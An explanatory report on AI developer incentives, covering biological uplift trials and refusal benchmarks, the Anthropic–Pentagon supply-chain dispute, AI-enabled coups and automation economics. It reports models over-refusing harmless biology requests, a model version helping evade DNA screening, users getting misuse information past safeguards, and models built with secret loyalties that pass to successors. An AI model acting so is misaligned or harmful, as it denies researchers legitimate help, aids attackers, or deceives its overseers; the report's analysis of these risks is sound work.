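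Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without it, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

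So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the success rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did reach 21 of 22 intermediate steps more often than the internet group. However, both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, and heavier users of AI were no more successful at growing cells.

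AI made much more difference to tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave written and multiple-choice questions to ten people from non-scientific backgrounds, and longer computing tasks to 47 people with scientific backgrounds. Participants with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. Nearly 90% reported no difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards.

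The most likely reason for the difference is that a chatbot can answer questions but can't supply manual skill. Hong and colleagues also found that the models often suggested the wrong materials, and a beginner may not notice such mistakes. But their trial ended in August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. On a virology test where experts scored 21.6%, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the questions it answered.

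A skilled group may gain more from an AI model than a beginner would, because its members can spot bad suggestions and already know how to work in a laboratory. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, on an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to work on a scientific problem with Mythos 5.2. Of the 16 who worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with Opus 5.5.

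These are opinions about time saved, not comparisons with a group that worked without AI. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. The exercise therefore suggests the model makes experts much faster at reading and analysis, but gives little sign that it can replace their judgement.

### What developers say about their models

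Anthropic uses two biological thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic placed the model at CB-1 but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1, with "some uncertainty", and kept its existing biological safeguards.

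The company decided that Mythos 5.2 also fell short of the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz agrees but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have met it. If a threshold depends on judgement, a company eager to release a model can persuade itself that the model falls just below it.

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biology and chemistry, according to Marshall and colleagues. Google placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its own critical level, although Gemini 3 Pro reached an early-warning threshold and Google added precautions to both. Both companies' newest models are more capable than these. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, points out that the companies' classifications are hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.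 It adds that developers give less consistent attention to the versions they offer trusted users, which often have the fewest restrictions.

### What a short test can catch

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows what a developer would lose by skipping outside tests. Companies that make custom DNA screen their orders, and one of SecureBio's tests measures whether a model will help someone get around that screening. With OpenAI's separate biological filters turned off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests for this help. Earlier models had refused all of them.

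SecureBio reported its preliminary findings four days after getting access. A week later, it received a new version that refused every request, even without the filters. If SecureBio hadn't run the test, OpenAI might have released the model with the filters as its only defence. The filters blocked every such request in the versions set up for release, but an attacker may find a way past them.

OpenAI ran this test, so the episode is evidence of a working safeguard in a company under heavy competitive pressure. It also suggests that useful testing can be quick, since the work took less than three weeks and may not have delayed the release.

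### How developers compare

The benchmark in *BioTIER* contains 398 hazardous requests that a model should refuse when they come from ordinary users and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Marshall and colleagues tested each request ten times on 52 models from ten developers. They repeated the test with four leading models on 2 July 2026.

| Developer and model | Weights | Hazardous requests refused, first run | Hazardous requests refused, July |
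| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 95% | 95% |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Closed | 80% | 68% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Closed | 67% | 52% |
| OpenAI, GPT-oss 120B | Open | 47% | Not repeated |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 46% | 74% |
| Z.AI, GLM 5.2 | Open | 33% | Not repeated |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 6% | Not repeated |

Mistral's models refused about 10% of the benchmark's requests, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 each refused less than 30%. Several AI companies helped fund the benchmark's development but had no role in choosing the requests or analysing the results.

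A developer can make a model refuse too many requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the hazardous requests, the highest share of any model, but it answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, while most models answered more than 98%. The harmless requests it refused were mostly close to dangerous subjects, so the result overstates the nuisance to someone with an ordinary biology question, though a virologist would notice it much more.

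Weidener and Brkić (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *RefusalBench*, using prompts from legitimate biological research at three levels of risk. Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Grok 4.20 was the best at distinguishing riskier prompts from harmless ones, although it had the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than earlier versions at making this distinction and no better at detecting the risky prompts. Nine models sometimes hedged but still gave partial help, which a simple count of refusals would miss.

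Developers can sometimes reduce both kinds of error. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of BioTIER's harmless requests on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing almost 99% of the hazardous ones. So large an improvement in a week suggests that crude filters cause some of the refusals of harmless requests, and that research can reduce them.

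Other developers have become more permissive. SecureBio found that Grok 4.7 went from refusing 88.5% of hazardous requests to about 80% in roughly a month, while answering slightly more harmless ones. xAI may have wanted to annoy fewer customers, or it may have made a mistake while adjusting its filters. Either way, a system card describes the safeguards at launch and may soon be out of date.

### Other companies' models and open weights

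An attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, so one provider can determine the risk even if others have strong filters, as in the earlier example of ten developers. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 hazardous requests in most attempts. Adding five more models raised the total only to 388.

However, BioTIER counts an answer even if it is incomplete or wrong. DeepSeek-V3.1 is also an old model, which may make its answers less useful. But open models keep improving, and Marshall and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate from May 2026 that they trail the best closed models by four months. If that lag applied to a dangerous biological skill, even perfect filters on every closed model would keep the skill from attackers for only four months.

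A four-month delay may still be valuable, since governments can use the time to prepare and the delay applies to each new skill. The estimate is for general capability, so open models' lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

Because users can strip the filters from an open-weight model, leaving dangerous material out of its training data gives more lasting protection. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training before publishing its weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate, but it was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%.

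Moonshot was willing to accept a lower score on a dangerous skill while competing with the best American models, which is some evidence that open-weight developers will sometimes give up some performance for caution. The result also suggests that removing the most obvious material leaves much of a skill intact, perhaps because a model that can program well can infer a good deal about hacking.

Removing dangerous material from training data could work better for biology than it did for hacking. Marshall and colleagues argue that the most dangerous topics make up a tiny part of the scientific literature, so a developer might be able to remove them with little loss to medicine. The protection could also be stronger if the missing knowledge is hard to work out from ordinary textbooks. But an attacker could give the model the missing papers or train it on them afterwards. A change in a hacking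 score also doesn't measure how much useful biology a developer would lose, and it doesn't show that Moonshot removed any biological material.

Retraining Kimi would be hard for a lone attacker. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) describes it as a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, which is too large for an ordinary computer.

### Skills, materials and other defences

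The laboratory trial supports the objection that information is not the main obstacle to a biological attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed, but 94% failed to complete the core tasks. A real attacker would also have to obtain the materials and find somewhere to work. Weak safeguards in mid-2025 probably did little to help an attacker.

This objection is weaker for people who already have the skills. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It is unclear from this wording what the scientists intended. But they were trained, and a model's help with planning and analysis could matter more to them than it did to the students in Boston.

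Some of the information is also available elsewhere. Measures of uplift account for this by comparing AI with other means, and the laboratory trial let its comparison group use the whole internet. Anthropic believes Fable 5 could give an attacker capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If Anthropic is right, the argument that everything is already online no longer holds for the newest models, though it may still hold for many of the requests their filters block.

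Unlike filters on a single model, controls on DNA synthesis work whichever model the attacker has consulted. They could well prevent more attacks per dollar than another round of improvements to Anthropic's filters. But an attacker could look for the DNA company that checks its orders least carefully, just as they could look for the AI model with the weakest safeguards. Models also still need safeguards, because a careless AI developer could release one that helps attackers evade DNA screening. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without any biological safeguards scored 69.8% on SecureBio's test of evading the screening.

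ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that recommends nine layers of defence. According to the analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but stopping a state weapons programme depends mostly on deterrence by other countries. A state might also be able to steal a frontier model's weights, in which case filters and user checks would not matter.

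Laboratory accidents can also cause harm without an attacker. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will lead more people to attempt ambitious experiments, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories with little safety training. A filter may stop some of them, but most of the work will be legitimate. Better laboratory safety would probably prevent more accidents than extra spending by AI developers.

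Developers also have unusually strong reasons to prevent a biological attack. An attack could kill their own staff and customers, bring lawsuits and lead governments to shut down their products. Anthropic's decision to block nearly all biology at the launch of Fable 5 is consistent with these reasons. But every developer has them, and refusal rates still range from 6% to 96%. Raj Panjabi, formerly the top biosecurity official at the White House, wants governments to set clear triggers for action in advance because voluntary safeguards are not enough (Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*).

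### Has competition made a biological attack likelier?

The first step in testing for amplification is to find a missing safeguard, which is easy. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 46% of hazardous requests when Marshall and colleagues first tested it, and 74% in July, after Google apparently added a stricter filter. Its answers to harmless requests hardly changed, so Google could probably have added this protection earlier with little inconvenience to its users. DeepSeek and Mistral left much larger gaps in their safeguards.

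The evidence that competition caused these gaps is thin. Anthropic's wish to avoid a delay made its filters too broad rather than too weak. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for many of the same customers, yet their refusal rates differ widely. Ignorance explains some failures better than competition does. On one of BioTIER's high-risk themes, most of the 52 models answered every request, and even Anthropic's best models answered most requests. Developers that publish weights may also do so because they value open research, whatever their rivals do.

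Whether better safeguards would have reduced the harm depends on the attacker. If Gemini refused a request in May, the attacker could have asked a more permissive model, so Google's filter would have helped only with tasks the other model could not do. Weak safeguards probably added little risk when beginners used mid-2025 models. They could add considerably more when a skilled group uses a late-2026 model, but no published trial has measured that.

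Competition may therefore have increased the risk of a biological attack, but the evidence does not establish this. The case would be stronger if a developer's records showed that it had weakened a biological filter or cut short a test to keep up with a rival. In the meantime, strengthening the safeguards on the most permissive capable models would probably reduce the risk more than further tightening the strictest ones. For open-weight models, developers have to do this before release.

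## Authoritarian power: surveillance, repression and the seizure of control

To prevent a biological attack, a developer mostly has to keep dangerous strangers from using its models. But the people who could use AI to repress a population may be the developer's own customers, investors, government or executives, and a filter does little to stop someone who can order the developer to remove it.

AI could strengthen authoritarian power by three routes, and a developer has a different way to resist each:

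- A developer may sell to an authoritarian government or take its money. It can refuse, at the price of lost contracts and capital.
- Any government, including an elected one, may use AI for mass surveillance or repression. A developer can restrict such uses and pay for monitoring of powerful customers.
- A small group may use AI to seize power or keep it. A developer can test its models for hidden loyalties and limit what its own leaders can do with them.

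### Authoritarian investors and customers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. But in a message to staff in July 2025, he said Anthropic would try to raise money from Qatar and the UAE, and admitted that taking it would "enrich dictators". The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as saying that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a hard principle to run a business on. Anthropic had earlier turned down Saudi money, according to American Bazaar, but now needed Gulf capital to stay competitive. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September.

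Few documents show the pressure of a race so plainly, because Amodei disliked the decision and made it anyway. How much harm followed is less clear, since a Gulf fund that profits from Anthropic's shares could have profited from another developer's instead. The greater danger is probably influence. A developer that will need a state's money again next year may hesitate to restrict how that state's police use its models. A state that hosts a developer's data centres could have even more influence, because it could seize the chips. Anthropic's public share sale makes it less dependent on any one government, but also means it can no longer choose all its shareholders.

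AI companies sometimes lose little money by turning away an authoritarian customer. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users wanted ChatGPT's help with code and sales material for a tool meant to monitor social media for protests against China. Losing a few accounts cost OpenAI almost nothing, but the ban probably didn't stop the project, because the tool itself seemed to run on another company's open-weight model. As with biological safeguards, a developer's refusal may keep a new capability from a foreign police force only until open models catch up.

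### Cheaper surveillance

Suppose a government wants to read the messages of 10 million people who each send 50 a day. If one person can read 2,000 messages a day, the government needs 250,000 readers. At 40 tokens a message, a model that costs 10 cents per million tokens could read all 20 billion tokens for $2,000 a day. Human readers may also leak what they see or warn their friends.

A democracy could do much of this without breaking its own laws. Officials may lawfully hold people's travel records, purchases and public posts in separate databases that nobody has time to combine, and an AI model could combine each person's records across the whole population. Amodei told the Pentagon that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible here. If he is right, a customer's promise to use a model only for lawful purposes protects people less than it seems to.

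### The retreat from bans on military use

OpenAI's usage policy banned military uses until January 2024. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, and withdrew the promise in February 2025. That July, the Pentagon brought in Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to work on national security tasks (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

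Working for an army doesn't necessarily mean helping a dictator, and defending a democracy may well protect people from one. The change in policy is still relevant because a developer that lifts a blanket ban has to judge which particular uses to allow. Competition for contracts could explain why several developers changed their policies within about a year, but so could a sincere change of mind about the dangers facing democracies, which is the reason Google's leaders gave.

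### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic refused to allow two uses. Most of the public evidence about what happened next comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed work such as offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the written terms. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. A monitoring tool gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the tool could not block requests.

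In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" if it wanted Claude on a new military platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried about gaps in the law on surveillance and said Claude was not reliable enough for weapons decisions where a mistake could be so grave. In January 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

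Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

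Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the official who had written the case for the designation, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract.

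Michael's case also included a question that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports in the court record that identify the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic might make its software stop working. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use. Developers may therefore be penalized for trying to find out what a powerful customer is doing.

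### The state as a source of pressure

A company that turns down a customer normally loses only that customer's business. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to another developer's model.

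In the models of AI races, the pressure to cut safety comes from rivalry between developers. In this case it came from a government, which could punish the developer as well as buy from its rivals. Those rivals made the threat easier to carry out, since the Pentagon could replace Claude, but the threat did not depend on them, because a government could use the Defense Production Act against a developer with no competitors.

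OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had described "safety theater". Fortune (2026) reported that he later apologised for the memo's tone, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms.

The Pentagon's requests to Anthropic's rivals are clearer than what those companies agreed to. Records a journalist obtained through a lawsuit show that the Pentagon wanted a model from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the contract it signed, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026). Under Hegseth's January order, later contracts should all allow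 any lawful use. His remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns suggests that they resisted little, though he was bargaining at the time and had reason to exaggerate.

A government can have legitimate reasons for wanting fewer refusals. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, needs to ask about dangerous diseases. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. But a model trained never to refuse its government would also help that government do things it shouldn't do.

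### Two courts

On 9 March, Anthropic sued in both California and Washington because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. It won in California, where Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. On 27 August, she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. She also found that the company did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which involves an adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

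On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which concerned a broader 2018 law on the security of government purchases. As Bot Mutiny recounts, Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that this law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do something, and that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, as she thought the law was aimed at deception and did not cover a supplier that openly enforces its restrictions. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

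Because the laws differ, both rulings on the definition can stand. The judges disagreed more directly about why the government acted. Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic for speaking out, and found it plausible that the government would then have quietly made a deal. The majority in Washington thought the government excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. If Lin is right, a developer might escape such punishment by keeping its objections private, which would leave voters knowing less about how their government uses AI. If the majority is right, refusing the term was enough on its own to get Anthropic excluded.

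On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

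The label may do more damage than its legal terms require. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the California court that the designation under review there would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon. Hegseth had announced a far broader restriction. Yet after the Washington ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers in Law360, suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

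### How AI could make a coup easier

Even a dictator needs soldiers who will fire, officials who will carry out orders and workers who will keep the economy going. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this need for cooperation. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that even established democracies would be at risk.

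The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse to take part. If it needs 100 people and each has a 95% chance of going along with it, the chance that nobody refuses is roughly 0.6%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance is roughly 77%. These figures assume that people decide independently. In a real coup, doubters often join whichever side seems to be winning, so plots that need many people succeed more often than the calculation implies.

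Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power. A leader could fill an army or a ministry with AI systems that openly obey that leader alone. Someone could also build a secret loyalty into a model, so that it appears to serve the law while working for one person. If that model helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, eventually to military systems. Finally, a few executives or officials could keep the most capable models to themselves. They could use millions of copies to design weapons or break into military systems without employing anyone who might raise the alarm.

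The argument depends on how much of an army's work machines can do. As long as human soldiers hold most of the weapons, a plotter still has to win them over. This is a reason to limit autonomous weapons apart from Amodei's doubts about their reliability. A perfectly reliable weapon that obeys one person would be more useful in a coup than one that makes mistakes. AI could also make coups harder, because developers might be able to train a model to refuse every unlawful order, whereas an officer may give in to threats or bribes.

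Many of the paper's recommendations for developers are meant to make such refusals dependable. It says developers should train models not to assist with a coup, write matching terms into government contracts and let several independent groups test whether the rules work. It also recommends that they check models, training data and training code for secret loyalties, and that their security be strong enough to stop even a senior executive from tampering with a model or getting a version without safeguards. Under the recommendations, developers would also tell outsiders how they use their computing power and what their models can do, and give several independent parties access to the strongest models.

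Developers could do some of this at little expense, but one that shared its strongest models early would lose part of its lead. A developer can also lose a government's business over contract terms, as Anthropic did. The Washington ruling may add to such losses, because a developer whose model refuses certain military orders could count as having manipulated the model's function.

Customers might pay for tests for hidden loyalties, which would let a developer earn back part of what it spends on testing. Michael worried in his own memo that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors", and any general or minister has reason to want a model that serves nobody else. The tests may miss a hidden loyalty, though, because a secretly loyal model would be built to pass them, and a president who had ordered the loyalty would not ask for a test.

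### The case against restraint

When a developer refuses an elected government, it puts its own judgement above that of people whom voters can remove. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses. *AI-Enabled Coups* gives some support to this objection because it lists the heads of AI companies among the most likely plotters, and a chief executive with a veto over an army would also be dangerous.

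Anthropic's restrictions fell well short of such a veto, because the company could not enforce them and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose any vendor it likes. Thayer's argument is a good reason for Congress, rather than a company, to decide how far the government may use AI to watch its citizens, but a much weaker reason to punish a company for declining.

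A more common objection is that restraint in democracies would hand the lead to China. If developers in democracies slow down or refuse military work while China's do not, an authoritarian state could end up with better weapons and set the terms for everyone else. Amodei argues that democracies should lead partly to avoid being overpowered. Developers can also use the need to stay ahead to justify almost anything that raises money, including taking investment from other authoritarian states.

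The objection is strong against a long pause that binds only one side, but weaker against limits on particular uses. Reading Americans' messages does little to deter a foreign army, so a ban on mass surveillance at home would give up almost no military advantage. Autonomous weapons are a harder case, because an enemy that has them may react faster than a military that waits for a human decision. But a weapon that picks the wrong target is no advantage, which is a reason for restraint that should weaken as the technology becomes more reliable.

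Measures against an AI race can also concentrate power. In several of the models of AI races, fewer competitors meant a lower risk of catastrophe, which might tempt a government to allow only one or two developers. But Davidson and colleagues treat concentration, both among AI projects and within the leading one, as a cause of coup risk. They advise governments to create a single central project only if it is necessary to reduce other dangers, and to build protection against a coup into any such project. A rule that slows every developer would avoid this trade-off better than licensing only one, provided the leading companies do not write the rule to keep smaller rivals out.

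### How much weak incentives add to the danger

The reasons Amodei gave at the time are unusually good evidence that competition changed a developer's decision about Gulf money. The evidence that the decision increased repression is poor. The same funds could have invested in other developers, and a Gulf government can buy access to a capable model without owning shares in its developer.

Government use of AI for surveillance lacks enforceable limits and monitoring by someone with the security clearance to see what the government is doing. Competition only partly explains why. The Pentagon refused to accept even limits that Anthropic could not enforce. However much Anthropic had spent on monitoring, it would have needed the Pentagon's permission to install it. A refusal by one developer also protects nobody if another takes the contract. If all four of the Pentagon's developers had insisted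 on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had a much harder choice, though it could still have tried to compel them. A law against using AI for mass surveillance would bind the government and every supplier.

There are no cases of the third route to examine. The only evidence is the expert estimates that Saeri and colleagues collected, which do not separate what developers could do from what governments could do. There is no record of a developer skipping a test for hidden loyalties to keep up with a rival. Competition could even reduce the risk, since several developers with similar models can check one another and none has exclusive access to the most capable systems.

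A race could still increase the risk of a coup if it led armies to adopt autonomous systems before anyone could properly test whose orders they would follow. The developer's incentives may also be worse here than for an ordinary accident. A chief executive would gain nothing from a pandemic that resulted from neglecting biosecurity, but could gain a great deal from seizing power at everyone else's expense. A chief executive planning a coup would therefore have a strong reason to leave out any audit that might expose it. Larger safety budgets would not solve this if the same person controlled them, so an effective audit would have to report to people the chief executive cannot dismiss.

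## Job displacement: where safety spending matters and where it does not

An AI system can put people out of work by doing what its developer designed it to do. If an insurer replaces its claims clerks with a system that handles claims well, no safeguard has failed, and a better filter would not have saved the clerks' jobs.

More safety spending could even lead to job losses. An insurer will hesitate to use a system to process claims if it invents facts or outsiders can easily trick it. A developer that fixes those faults gives the insurer another reason to buy the system and employ fewer people. Delaying a release, however, gives everyone more time to adjust.

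Weak incentives could still make job losses worse in three ways. Competition between developers may bring labour-replacing AI sooner. Competition between employers may push each to automate more than is good for employers and workers as a whole. Developers also have little reason to pay for forecasts, retraining or a slower introduction, because most of the benefit would go to other people.

### How fast the capability is arriving

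*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Competition may well have sped this up, but a developer without rivals would want the same customers. Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn’t Nigh*, quotes Anthropic's estimate for investors that knowledge workers produced more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025. Scherer infers that the company hopes to perform nearly all such work, although the quoted passage is about making knowledge workers more productive. With so much money available, competition probably affects when the technology arrives more than whether it does.

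Slower job displacement means fewer dismissals. Suppose an occupation will need 30% fewer people, and 4% of its workers retire or change careers each year. If the change takes nine years, employers can make the reduction by not replacing those who leave. If it takes three years, departures cover only about 12 of the 30 percentage points, and employers have to dismiss the remaining workers. Even slower displacement shuts out newcomers, and it makes customers wait longer for cheaper services.

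A score of 41.3% does not mean that AI can replace 41.3% of freelancers, because a job usually includes more than separate projects, such as finding out what a client wants and answering for mistakes. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not whole jobs. An employer also can't know in advance which four projects out of ten the agent will do well. If a skilled person has to check all ten and redo six, the employer still needs that person for much of the work.

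Employment depends on demand too. If AI halves the labour needed for a translation and the lower price doubles the number of translations people order, translators have as much work as before. But freelancers could earn less without losing any projects to AI, if clients demand lower prices by threatening to switch to it.

### A model of excessive automation

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models employers who automate too much even though they all foresee the consequences. In the model, an industry consists of several identical firms, and people do all the work at first. Each firm then decides, once and at the same time as the others, what share of its tasks to hand to AI.

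Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so automating it saves $70. Fitting AI into the business gets harder as the firm automates more tasks. The first task costs almost nothing to convert, and each percentage point of tasks automated adds $1 to the cost of converting the next one.

In the model, a worker who loses $100 in wages recovers $30 from another job or government support. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the remaining $70 loss reduces the industry's sales by $35. The model assumes that the firms' owners spend nothing on these products.

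If seven firms share the industry's sales equally, the firm that automated the task loses only $5 of the $35, and its six rivals lose the other $30. The firm therefore keeps automating until converting another task would cost $65, which happens at 65% of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would take the whole $35 into account and stop at 35% of their tasks.

More generally, let s be the saving on a task, ℓ the sales that the industry loses, N the number of firms and k the rate at which conversion gets more expensive. Each firm automates a share

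(s − ℓ/N)/k,

while the share that would give the firms the highest joint profit is (s − ℓ)/k. The difference, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, grows with the number of firms. (Both formulas apply only when they give a share between 0 and 1.)

The paper's illustrative values, which are the ones used here, imply the following results:

| | Tasks automated | Extra profit per $100 of original wages | Fall in workers' income |
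| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One firm, or all firms deciding together | 35% | $6.13 | 24.5% |
| Seven competing firms | 65% | $1.63 | 45.5% |
| Very many competing firms | 70% | $0 | 49% |

Competition leaves both owners and workers worse off. An agreement to limit automation would be hard to keep, because each firm's most profitable level of automation is the same whatever its rivals do. If four of the seven firms made the decision jointly, they would automate 50% of their tasks, and the other three would still automate 65%.

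A tax of $30 on each automated task would make a firm pay for the sales its rivals lose when it automates, and would bring the share of tasks automated back to 35%. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would not change the firm's decision. Retraining would narrow the gap by helping displaced workers earn more elsewhere. If those workers ended up earning more than before, firms would automate too little.

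Better AI makes the problem worse in this model. When AI produces more per task than a person does, each firm automates further to take sales from the others, and these gains cancel out. A developer that spends money to make its system more dependable could therefore add to the excess automation. A single developer with an excellent safety record could also sell to all seven firms and start the same competition to automate.

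The model leaves out some benefits because the results in the table count money rather than the goods it buys. The firms produce as much as before and lower their prices until they have sold everything, so people who keep their jobs can buy more with the same pay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that measuring in money understates what consumers gain when AI is more productive than people.

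Governments can also respond to a fall in spending. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) starts from a similar problem, in which firms automate without considering the sales other firms lose as a result, and adds a central bank. If the bank does nothing, automation can cause a slump with high unemployment. If it keeps everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom. Workers' share of income still falls, but after a while they can consume more than before because the economy produces much more.

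The bank might not achieve full employment alone. Full employment requires lower real wages at first, which means higher inflation. Later, interest rates may already be at zero while demand is still weak. Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour to help. They do not predict a slump.

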